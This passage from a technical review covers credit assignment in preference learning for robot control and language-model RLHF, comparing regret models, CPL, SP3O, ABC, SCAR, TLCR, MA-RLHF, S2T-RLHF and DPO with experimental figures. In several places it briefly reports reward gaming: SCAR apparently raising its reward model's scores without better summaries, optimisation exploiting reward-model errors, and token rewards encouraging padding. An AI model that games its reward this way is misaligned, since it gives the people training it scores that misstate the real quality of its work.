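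The researchers kept 50 of the 143 participants, after removing 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 answers. The table shows the weight on each part of the formula above in each model, along with the model's average cross-entropy loss on answers not used to fit it.

| Model | Value at start | Rewards | Value at end | Loss |
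|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Summed reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Weights fitted to the answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

The regret model predicts the answers better than summed reward, but neither predicts individual answers well. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 54% would have a loss of 0.62, and one that gave 56% would have a loss of about 0.57. According to the fitted weights, people counted the value at the end of the clip almost as much as the rewards, and the value at the start about half as much. Allowing for a fixed chance of a random click, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, didn't improve any of the models.

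The gap between the models may be smaller on ordinary queries, because the researchers chose many pairs on which the models disagree. Removing participants who misunderstood the rules also helped the regret model, which assumes people recognise good decisions. But other choices worked against the regret model. The game makes bad moves easy to spot and the best route hard to work out, and the researchers collected a second batch of answers solely to help the summed-reward model. Without this batch, the summed-reward model learned rewards that produced a policy worse than random driving.

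Both models always produced a near-optimal policy for the van when given about 180 answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to 90 answers. In this game, assuming the wrong model mainly meant that more answers were needed, provided the queries were varied enough.

### Do people know the best policy?

Estimating regret means comparing a decision with the best one. Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know the optimal policy, in which case they can't estimate regret meaningfully. The objection has little force for a game with a handful of rules, but it is more serious for a four-legged robot, since hardly anybody knows which joint movements produce the fastest run.

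Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model becomes less accurate where people have less expertise. They compare its assumption to a common one in learning from demonstrations, that people can perform the task optimally or nearly so. But in their study, the regret model predicted the answers better even though participants could rarely have worked out the best route, so a rough idea of the best policy may be enough. Someone who knows only that closer is better will still prefer the approaching hand, although they might wrongly mark down a necessary detour around an obstacle.

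People may also judge a clip mostly by how good its final state is. Knox and colleagues tested a model that adds the value of the final state to the sum of rewards and ignores the value of the starting state. Rewards learned with the regret model performed as well or better. The fitted weight on the starting state's value was −0.53, about halfway between the two models, so the evidence that people look ahead is stronger than the evidence that they fully correct for where a clip began.

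The algorithm also needs the optimal policy. To calculate regret under a candidate reward, it has to solve the task for that reward, and do so again each time the candidate is adjusted. Knox and colleagues avoid this by preparing 70 policies in advance and recording how much of each feature, such as brick or coins, each policy accumulates when it starts from each square. The value of a policy under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the best of the 70 approximates the optimum. This works for a reward with six features on a small grid, but finding suitable policies and features for a robot is much harder.

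### A reward that already looks ahead

Most preference-based algorithms fit a function of state and action to people's answers and treat it as the reward. If people judge by regret, the function that fits best is the advantage. In the task where the true reward is −1 for every step, whichever way the hand moves, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the button, −1 for staying put and −2 for a step away. A network fitted to people's answers would learn these advantages, possibly shifted by a constant, instead of the true reward.

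In that case, the people answering have already done the temporal credit assignment. Each step's score reflects its long-run consequences, so the agent can pick the highest-scoring action in each state without a value network. This also complicates checking a learned reward against the hidden one step by step, because with human answers a poor match may mean that the network has correctly learned advantages.

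In practice, algorithms treat the fitted function as a reward and train a policy to maximise its sum. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that treating advantages as rewards is harmless if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the highest possible total is 0, and the agent gets it only by acting optimally throughout. Using advantages this way can also speed up policy training. Across 100 small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience with a learned advantage than with the true reward.

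Errors in the learned advantages can do more damage. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between equally long segments, so the best action may not score 0. The agent may then delay the end of an attempt or rush towards it, as in the earlier examples of hovering and falling over. Picking the highest-scoring action in each state avoids both problems, because the constant doesn't change the order of the actions.

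Knox and colleagues use the total reward of loops, segments that start and end in the same state, to predict how the agent will go wrong. If some loop has a positive total, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating it and never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to end the episode. In 1,080 simulated runs on 90 grid worlds, summing the scores gave a different result from picking the highest-scoring action in only 75 runs, and 73 of those differences were in the predicted direction.

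A partial remedy is to pad finished attempts with extra steps that have zero reward and include these steps in the queries. The comparisons then involve attempts of different lengths, which provides evidence about the constant. This moved the best scores closer to zero but didn't remove the bias. A program that follows the regret model gave all the answers in these experiments, so the results show what effect the mistake would have if people judged by regret, but they don't show whether people judge that way.

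### Training the policy directly

If the fitted function is an advantage, an algorithm can leave out the reward and fit the policy itself. In Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), Hejna and colleagues do this using a form of reinforcement learning that also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. With this bonus, the optimal policy satisfies

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s),$$

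where the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Replacing the advantages in the regret model with this expression gives a loss that contains only the policy,

$$L_{\text{CPL}}=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\exp\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a^+_t\mid s^+_t)}{\exp\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a^+_t\mid s^+_t)+\exp\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a^-_t\mid s^-_t)}\right],$$

where + marks the preferred segment and − the other. With $\alpha=1$ and no discounting, the fraction has a simple meaning. If the policy would take all the actions in the preferred segment with probability 0.30 and all those in the other with probability 0.12, it equals $0.30/(0.30+0.12)\approx 0.71$. Training pushes the fraction towards 1. Direct preference optimisation applies a related idea to text.

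A policy's action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they can't all be shifted by an arbitrary constant, as a learned reward can. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy given unlimited answers that follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions that never appear in the data.

On Meta-World tasks with camera images as input, CPL matched earlier methods that rely on reinforcement learning. It ran 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter as many parameters. With denser preference data, it outperformed them on five of six tasks.

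CPL removes the need for temporal credit assignment but doesn't solve preference credit assignment. For a preferred segment, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is $-\alpha\gamma^t(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the preference. This is the same at every step except for the discount factor $\gamma^t$. If the arm drifts and then touches the button in the preferred segment, training on that preference makes both the drifting and the touch more likely, and other comparisons have to correct the drifting.

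A learned policy or advantage function also depends on the environment's dynamics. If somebody puts a barrier in front of the button, the agent can still use a reward for pressing it to learn a new route, but the old advantages favour the blocked route. Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation to changed environments as a reason to learn a reward function.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

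Hindsight Preference Learning keeps the reward model but lets the reward for a step depend on the next $k$ steps, $r(s_t,a_t\mid\sigma_{t:t+k})$. In the earlier gambling example, the model can learn separate rewards for gambles that win and gambles that lose. If these rewards are 3 and −2, and the gamble wins one time in ten, the policy trains on an average reward of $0.1\times3+0.9\times(-2)=-1.5$ for gambling.

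A stretch of future states and actions contains too many numbers to average over directly, so Gao, Fang and colleagues use an encoder network to compress it into a short list of numbers $z$. A decoder learns to reconstruct the future from $z$, and a third network learns which values of $z$ are likely after a given state and action. All three train on unlabelled trajectories. The reward model then learns from people's answers, using the $z$ of the future that actually followed. To label data for policy training, the program draws several likely values of $z$ and averages the resulting rewards.

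This approach doesn't require people to know the optimal policy or to think beyond the end of the clip. But the average depends on what the recorded behaviour usually led to. If a robot arm usually dropped objects after picking them up, even a good grasp can get a low reward.

With human answers, the method averaged 90.0 on the four hopper and walker datasets mentioned earlier, compared with 77.7 for a standard reward model and 80.6 for *Preference Transformer*. Its lead was much larger on a dataset in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, where it scored 70.9, the standard reward model 14.1 and *Preference Transformer* 11.2. Imitating the preferred segments without a reward model scored 36.4 on that dataset, better than either of the other reward models. On a second pen dataset, the method scored 33.1, only slightly ahead of imitation at 31.1.

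Looking further ahead generally improved performance up to a point, after which performance fluctuated or fell. Gao, Fang and colleagues suspect that longer futures are harder to compress accurately.

### Estimating how the current policy will continue

In SP3O, which appeared in August 2026, Assmus and colleagues assume that people estimate how the policy they are watching will do after the clip ends. For segments of $L$ steps, the probability of preferring the first is the logistic function of the difference between the two segments' scores,

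$$R(\sigma)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L).$$

Here $R(\sigma)$ is the discounted reward before the last step, and $\hat Q$ is the person's estimate of the return from the last step onwards if the same policy continues. The estimate can be wrong by up to $\nu$.

People may find this easier than judging regret, because the clip shows how the policy behaves. But early in training, a policy that moves at random has similarly poor prospects from most states, so this model predicts weaker preferences than the regret model for the pairs that are hardest to judge. The model also ignores the value of the starting state, so a clip can score higher just because the hand began close to the button. The answers about the delivery van suggest that people partly correct for this.

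SP3O improves the policy without fitting a reward model or a value network.

1. A reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a recent copy of the policy, produces trajectories. The program cuts them into segments and draws pairs, choosing earlier segments more often.
2. Several judges answer each query. If 37 out of 50 prefer the first segment, the estimated probability is 0.74, and inverting the logistic function gives a difference in score of $D=\log(0.74/0.26)\approx1.05$.
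3. The program adjusts the policy $\pi$ to increase the average of

$$D\prod_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\pi(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before the update.

This average estimates how much better $\pi$ is than $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If $D$ is positive, making the actions in the first segment more likely increases the average. The ratios correct for the segments coming from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of $\pi$. If $\pi$ is 10% more likely than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to take each action in the first segment, that segment's ratios multiply to 1.6 over 5 steps but 117 over 50. The program therefore clips each ratio to keep it close to 1. Assmus and colleagues prove that, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, comparing segments gives the same direction of improvement as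 comparing full trajectories.

SP3O was tested on three simulated robots, with 100 runs per setting, against three other methods that don't fit a reward model but compare whole trajectories. As trajectories got longer, SP3O's average reward per step improved or held steady on every robot, while each of the other methods got worse on at least one. At the longest length tested, SP3O with the best of its three segment lengths beat all the other methods on each robot.

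The comparison doesn't include CPL or any method with a reward model, so it doesn't show that leaving out the reward model helps. SP3O also needs a very large number of answers. With attempts of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, it takes 900 pairs per update to show the judges as many steps as the trajectory methods do. At 50 simulated answers per pair, that is 4.5 million answers over the 100 updates, compared with 5,500 human answers per Atari game in 2017. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and suggest using AI judges.

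SP3O also made a language model's text less toxic by comparing single sentences instead of full continuations. It matched the better of two rival methods on short texts. As the texts got longer, it reduced toxicity faster, while both rival methods slowed down. A classifier scored each sentence on its own, so this test doesn't involve estimating the future.

### Why segments can be too short or too long

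Assmus and colleagues also derive a limit on the error when a program estimates the value of a policy from $N$ steps of clips. With probability $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2}+\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

The first term is sampling error, which grows with $L$ because the same number of steps yields fewer segments when each one is longer. The second term comes from the person misjudging the future, which matters less when the segment shows more of it. The table gives both terms for $\gamma=0.99$, $N=1{,}000{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\nu=10$.

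| Segment length $L$ | Sampling error | Misjudged future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 300 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 6.1 |

With a larger $N$, the sampling error shrinks and the best segment length increases. To test this, Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah with segments of 5 to 40 steps and six different budgets, averaging over 4,000 runs. The best length did increase with the budget.

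This agrees with the formula but doesn't confirm its explanation. The simulated judges in the experiment based the future value on what the robot went on to do in that attempt. Their errors therefore came from luck, which averages out over many attempts, whereas the second term describes a misjudgement that can persist however many clips people watch. The formula also assumes that people can judge a 300-step clip as easily as a 5-step one. At the speed of the clips in *S-EPOA*, 300 steps last nine seconds, and a person remembering two such clips may well make more mistakes.

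## How is credit assigned when the trajectory is a text?

A language model writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes this in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current one with that token added. The finished response is the trajectory. The transitions are not random, so generating text is simpler than controlling a robot in one respect. But GPT-2, the small language model in one of the paper's experiments, chooses among 50,257 tokens at every step, so it almost never visits the same state twice.

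People compare two whole responses to the same prompt. A reward model for text, unlike one for a robot, usually reads the complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and produces a single score, $r(x,y)$. Fitting this model doesn't require dividing a preference among steps, although the model can still reward the wrong features of a response. Policy training then has to divide the single score among perhaps 200 tokens.

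### One score at the last token

The standard method gives token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens the reward

$$R_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\mathbb 1[t=T]\,r(x,y).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The last term is zero except at the final token. The other term penalises drifting from the frozen copy. With $\beta=0.1$, a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 receives a penalty of $0.1\log 2\approx0.07$. On average, these penalties add up to $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. They provide feedback at every token, but not about what people like.

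A value network assigns credit to earlier tokens by predicting the final score from unfinished text. If we ignore the penalty and discounting, a token's advantage is the change in this prediction when the token is added. Suppose the prompt is "The film was" and the network predicts a final score of 1. After "slow" it predicts −1, after "but" it predicts 1.5, and after "moving" the response ends with a score of 3. The three tokens get advantages of −2, +2.5 and +1.5, which add up to the improvement from 1 to 3. An accurate value network would therefore already give each token its own credit.

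Early in training, the network is inaccurate. If it predicts 0 for every unfinished text, the prediction error at the last token equals the whole score. PPO, the usual algorithm, passes this error back to earlier tokens and typically shrinks it at each step. If it keeps 95% per token, a token 100 places before the end gets 0.6% of the final score. If it keeps 100%, every token gets the full score, and a false statement is reinforced as strongly as the correct statements around it.

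Chan and colleagues had GPT-2 write film reviews of 20 to 30 tokens, then longer ones of up to 160. Standard training became less stable as the reviews got longer, and often lost a good policy it had already found. The successful runs with longer reviews did about as well as those with short ones.

### Sharing out the score by attention

Chan and colleagues' remedy, Attention Based Credit (ABC), divides the final score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's last-layer attention weights, averaged over the attention heads. If a response scores 4 and its three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, they get 0.4, 0.8 and 2.8. The reward model has already computed these weights, so the method adds little computation.

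This division doesn't change which policy is best, because the shares add up to the original score and, without discounting, their timing doesn't affect the total. It changes how far ahead the value network has to predict rewards.

The table compares ABC with standard training and with a version that gives every token an equal share of the reward. The figures are average rewards during training.

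| Task | Standard | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Helpful replies | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On helpful replies, dividing the reward equally among tokens provides most of the gain, even though it doesn't identify which tokens mattered. The gain there seems to come mainly from spreading out the reward. On film reviews, the attention weights make a clear difference.

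As with robots, attention weights are doubtful evidence of importance. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example film review in which ABC assigns much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the words that make the review positive. The weights are also never negative, so if a response has a positive score, even its worst sentence gets a positive share.

### Shapley values

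SCAR uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns together. The members of the group are the tokens, phrases or sentences of a response. Let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score for the text when only the parts in $S$ are present. With $N$ parts, part $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ \text{without}\ i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all possible orders of adding the parts. Suppose a film review has two parts, A ("I laughed") and B ("from start to finish"). A alone scores 1, B alone scores 0, and together they score 3.

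| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 2 |
| B, then A | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

A gets 2 and B gets 1, which add up to 3. A part that usually lowers the score gets a negative share. ABC can't give a negative share to any part of a response with a positive score. In Cao and colleagues' example review, "moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" gets +2.2, while "disturbing to sit through" gets negative credit.

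The Shapley value divides the score of a finished text among its parts, but training should reinforce a part according to how much better it is than what the model usually writes at that point. If the model almost always continues "I laughed" with "from start to finish", writing B is barely an improvement, although B's share is 1. SCAR therefore uses the shares as rewards rather than as advantages. The value network learns to predict a reward close to 1 after "I laughed", so B's advantage is close to zero.

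Computing exact shares for 20 parts would require over a million scores from the reward model. Cao and colleagues reduce this number by splitting longer responses into phrases or sentences. They also use an approximation, the Owen value, which includes or removes distant parts of the text in whole blocks. With this approximation, the number of scores grows with the square of the number of parts.

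A more basic problem is that SCAR uses the reward model to score incomplete texts, with blanks in place of the missing parts. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its score for "____ from start to finish" may mean very little.

Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on the same three kinds of task that Chan and colleagues used, with five runs per method. The table gives the average reward on test prompts after training.

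| Task | Standard | Equal shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful replies | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The large gain on summaries is smaller under another judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, preferred SCAR's summaries to those from standard training 61% of the time. If the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, SCAR's lead of 2.75 corresponds to a preference of about 94%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 94% comes from an average and the 61% from individual comparisons. Still, the gap suggests that SCAR partly learned to raise its reward model's scores without improving the summaries. The reward model matched human choices on only about 74% of held-out pairs.

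### Labels from minimal edits

In *TLCR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) train a separate network to judge tokens. They give GPT-4 a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and ask it to improve the rejected one with as few changes as possible. If it changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a program labels "Sydney" as negative, "Canberra" as positive and the other tokens as neutral.

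A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict these labels from the prompt and the text up to the token. Its training target is 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. During reinforcement learning, if the discriminator assigns a token a probability $D$ of being positive, the token gets a reward of $2D-1$. A probability of 0.9 therefore gives a reward of 0.8, and a probability of 0.5 gives zero.

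This resembles PRIMT's editing of robot trajectories and has the same weakness. GPT-4 is given the response people preferred but has to infer why they preferred it. If people rejected a response for its patronising tone and GPT-4 corrects a date instead, the discriminator learns from the change in date rather than from the tone.

The token rewards also don't add up to any score that the whole response received, so the best policy can change. For example, a response of 100 tokens with an average reward of 0.1 earns 10 without discounting, and padding it to 200 similar tokens raises the total to 20. These rewards therefore encourage padding, though the penalty for drifting from the original model may limit it.

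Yoon and colleagues report consistent improvements over single scores and over fixed token rewards of −1, 0 and 1. As a control, they also run ordinary training on pairs of rejected responses and GPT-4's edits. Without this control, any improvement could come from GPT-4's help alone.

### Fewer, larger actions

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) leaves the score at the end and reduces the number of actions before it. The model still writes single tokens, but the algorithm treats a group of neighbouring tokens as one action when it estimates values and updates the policy. With groups of five, the token 100 places before the end is 20 actions away. If 95% of the final surprise carries back across each action, that token gets 36% of it instead of 0.6%.

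If each group contains one token, the method is the standard one. If the whole response is one group, the method approaches algorithms such as GRPO, which assign a single advantage to a complete response. Chai and colleagues tried groups of fixed length, groups of random length, groups based on grammar and groups based on how predictable the tokens are. Fixed length worked best, which suggests that shortening the distance to the score matters more than keeping meaningful phrases together.

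The MA-RLHF paper reports that its method matched standard training's performance 1.7 to 2 times as fast and then continued to improve. The largest reported gains were 30% on summarization and code generation, 18% on dialogue and 8% on question answering, with models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The human and GPT-4 comparisons used only 50 examples per task, so a preference rate near 50% could be off by about 14 percentage points.

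### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that assigning credit more finely is not always better. People can judge whether a sentence makes a correct claim or an appropriate refusal, but they can rarely judge a single token this way. A reward model's score is also noisy, and splitting it very finely can turn its quirks into strong signals for particular words. S2T-RLHF therefore divides the score among sentences first and makes only limited adjustments within them.

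1. For each sentence, the program makes up to three copies of the response with one word of that sentence deleted. It records how the score changes and how the sentence's embedding changes. The embedding is the list of numbers by which the language model represents the sentence.
2. A regression finds an influence vector $v_i$ for sentence $i$, which predicts the change in score from the change in embedding.
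3. The program looks for positive weights $\beta_i$ that satisfy $\beta_iu_i=1$, where $u_i=\sum_j\beta_j\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$. Each sentence's share of the score is $u_i/\sum_j u_j$. The rule is based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how to divide a joint gain.
4. A small network splits each sentence's share among its tokens, using positive weights that add up to 1. It learns together with the policy.
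5. The resulting share $w_t$ of each token adjusts the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

$$A_t=A\Big[(1-m)+m\,\text{clip}\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average share, $m$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and clipping keeps the ratio within fixed limits.

Suppose a response has two sentences of ten tokens each, whose influence vectors are at right angles and have lengths 2 and 1. Solving step 3 gives $u_1=2$ and $u_2=1$, so the sentences get two thirds and one third of the score. If each sentence's share is split equally among its tokens, $w_t/\bar w$ is 1.33 for tokens in the first sentence and 0.67 for those in the second. With $A=3$ and $m=0.5$, their advantages are 3.5 and 2.5, respectively.

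In this example, reversing the first influence vector would leave both shares unchanged, even though the sentence would then lower the score instead of raising it. The adjustment in step 5 is also never negative, so every token in a response moves in the same direction. Chen and colleagues list this shared direction as one cause of unstable training, but their method varies only how strongly it pushes each token.

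### How S2T-RLHF compares

Chen and colleagues object that ABC's attention weights may not reflect what caused the score, that TLCR needs an extra model, that MA-RLHF's groups are fixed in advance, and that SCAR is sensitive to noise in the reward model. The objection to ABC is sound, but the others are weaker. S2T-RLHF also trains an extra network, though a small one, and relies on the reward model's scores for text with words deleted, which is often ungrammatical. Chai and colleagues got their best results from fixed groups that ignored grammar, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that credit should follow units of meaning.

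The main experiments trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to give helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4o-mini and a larger reward model compared its replies with those from other methods, and some comparisons ended in ties.

| Compared with | GPT-4o-mini: win | GPT-4o-mini: lose | Reward model: win | Reward model: lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53 | 37 | 51 | 40 |
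| ABC | 52 | 38 | 49 | 44 |
| SCAR | 48 | 43 | 46 | 44 |

S2T-RLHF clearly leads standard training but leads SCAR only slightly. On four other sets of prompts, which mostly test for toxic or unsafe replies, it beat standard training every time but lost to ABC on two sets and to SCAR on one.

The evidence on stability is mixed. With S2T-RLHF, the quantity that PPO maximises changed by an average of 0.001 between checkpoints in the first 1,000 steps, compared with 0.011 for standard training. The gap was much smaller between steps 5,000 and 6,000, at 0.007 against 0.011. S2T-RLHF's rewards also varied more within a batch, and its policy ended up farther from the original model. In a run with about three times the usual learning rate, the rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for long periods, while S2T-RLHF's did not. This supports Chen and colleagues' concern about fine-grained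 credit, but it is only one illustrative run.

A training step takes 21.2 seconds with S2T-RLHF, 11.7 with standard training, 13.2 with ABC and 27.0 with SCAR. The deletions in step 1 account for nearly all the extra time. When Chen and colleagues skipped the bargaining and gave every sentence an equal share, the win rate against standard training fell only from 53.3% to 51.4%. Training was less smooth with equal shares, but that version may be the better choice for many purposes.

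### What direct preference optimisation learns about tokens

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), like CPL, fits the policy directly to comparisons. Its loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ is

$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t q(y^+_t)-\sum_t q(y^-_t)\Big),\qquad q(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each response's score is a sum of token scores $q$, so the method produces a number for every token without anyone having labelled tokens.

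Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that these numbers are meaningful credit. Let $V$ be the best achievable expected score from an unfinished text, with the penalty for drifting included. For the best policy,

$$q(y_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

with the actual score in place of $V(s_{t+1})$ after the last token. This is the same rule as in the "slow but moving" example, where the tokens got −2, +2.5 and +1.5. The sum over a response is $r(x,y)-V(x)$, and $V(x)$ cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. Comparisons of whole responses are therefore enough to learn token credit in principle.

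The result describes the best policy, which training may not reach. For a single pair, the slope of the loss is the same for every $q$ in the preferred response, as with the flat rewards of robot models. But if both responses begin with the same 50 tokens, the scores of those tokens cancel, and training changes only the scores from the first difference onwards. It changes all of these, including the scores of harmless words, until other comparisons correct them.

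In the toxicity experiment by Assmus and colleagues, a version of DPO was one of the two methods that slowed down on longer texts. This is only weak evidence against relying on implicit credit, because longer texts contain more sentences and so gave SP3O more comparisons per step, while DPO always had at most eight.

Another method, RTO, uses DPO's token scores as rewards for PPO. Chen and colleagues object that RTO inherits the limits of DPO's assumptions about preferences, but they don't include it in their experiments.

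### Labels on reasoning steps

All these methods estimate information that annotators never gave. Annotators can instead label the parts of a response. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels led to better results than a single score for the whole response. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem has ten steps and goes wrong at the fourth. Comparing it with a correct solution shows only that something is wrong, whereas labelling the steps shows where. Labelling requires up to ten judgements instead of one, each from somebody who can check the mathematics.

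Redistributing a score is a poor substitute here, especially when a program checks only the final answer. Deleting the fourth step then leaves the score unchanged, so the Shapley value gives all the credit to the line with the answer, and SCAR has the same problem as standard training. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit such checkers. Chen and colleagues expect step-level supervision to work better than their own method for proofs and code.

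A program can also estimate the value of a step by having the model finish the solution many times, starting from just before the step and from just after it. If eight of ten attempts succeed from before the fourth step and two of ten from after it, the step lowered the chance of success by about 0.6. This replaces the annotators with computation, but it needs a reliable way to check answers, which doesn't exist for a task like writing a tactful email.

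### Better results or faster training?

Dividing a fixed score differently can't raise the best score that a model could reach. Chan and colleagues therefore expected ABC to make training faster and steadier more than to improve the final policy. On film reviews, ABC needed fewer than half the steps to reach the highest reward that standard training achieved. Chai and colleagues' strongest claim is also about speed. In the toxicity experiment, the methods reached similar toxicity for a given distance from the original model, so SP3O's advantage on long texts was also speed.

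Spreading the reward evenly across the text may also have sped up learning without improving the final result. On helpful replies, it beat standard training when Chan and colleagues averaged results over the course of training, but lost to it when Cao and colleagues tested the models after training. The two experiments used similar models and the same code base.

Final results can still improve, because neural network training can get stuck or fail. SCAR scored higher than standard training even after convergence, and a language model judge preferred ABC's replies to standard ones in 69% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues gave all methods the same number of steps, so some of their wins may reflect faster learning. Each of their steps also took 1.8 times as long as a standard one. The most relevant comparison is Cao and colleagues' plot of reward against computing time on summaries. SCAR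 did best when it divided the score among phrases, but did worse than ABC when it used single tokens. The plot shows only one run per method.

Stronger optimisation can also exploit errors in the reward model sooner. For example, if the reward model overrates confident language, a method that identifies which words raise the reward will find and reward the confident ones. Chan and colleagues saw no more of this exploitation with ABC than with standard training, but say they didn't explore it fully.

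### When two responses hardly differ

Query ambiguity takes a different form in text, where annotators are more likely to see two equally good replies than two complete failures. This is because a language model can usually write a passable reply before preference training begins. Both replies often come from the same model and prompt, which makes them similar. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.95 at each of 20 positions. Two samples then both consist entirely of these tokens with probability $0.95^{40}\approx0.13$, so about one pair in eight is identical. Longer replies rarely match exactly, but many are paraphrases of each other.

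In Chen and colleagues' main comparisons of replies from differently trained models, GPT-4o-mini rated 9% to 11% of pairs as ties. With smaller models, it rated 13% to 19% as ties. Two replies sampled from a single model would presumably tie more often.

Assmus and colleagues dropped every pair whose toxicity scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. SP3O also pairs sentences at random, including sentences from different texts, so near-duplicates should be less common.

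Another option is to write several replies and have the annotator compare those with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The pair will be easier to judge, but the annotator's choice may be too predictable to teach the reward model much, as with CLARIFY's clearest pairs. Like edited robot trajectories, near-identical replies can still help to locate credit if they differ in a single fact that the annotator can check.

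### Conversations and tool use

An agent that repairs software or plans a journey alternates between writing text and reading responses from a search engine, a program or a person. Its trajectory can have many turns, whereas the text experiments described here all train single responses. A turn would be a natural unit for grouping tokens or dividing a score. Methods that delete parts of the trajectory would be harder to apply, because if a search request is removed, later turns still refer to results that the agent never asked for.

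Search results also depend partly on chance. Assmus and colleagues point out that DPO assumes predictable transitions, which holds for adding a token to a text but not for calling a search engine. Suppose an agent sends the same query in two attempts. In the first, the search returns a useful page and the agent summarises it. In the second, the search returns nothing and the agent says so. People prefer the first attempt. Because the query is the same in both, its probability cancels out of the DPO loss, so training makes the summary more likely and the honest admission less likely, even though the admission was the best reply available.

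SP3O's theory allows random transitions, but its text experiment had none. Comparing two continuations from the same point, after the same search result, would remove the effect of luck in this example. That requires restoring the agent's environment exactly, which is feasible when the environment is a copy of a code repository but not when somebody has already read an email.
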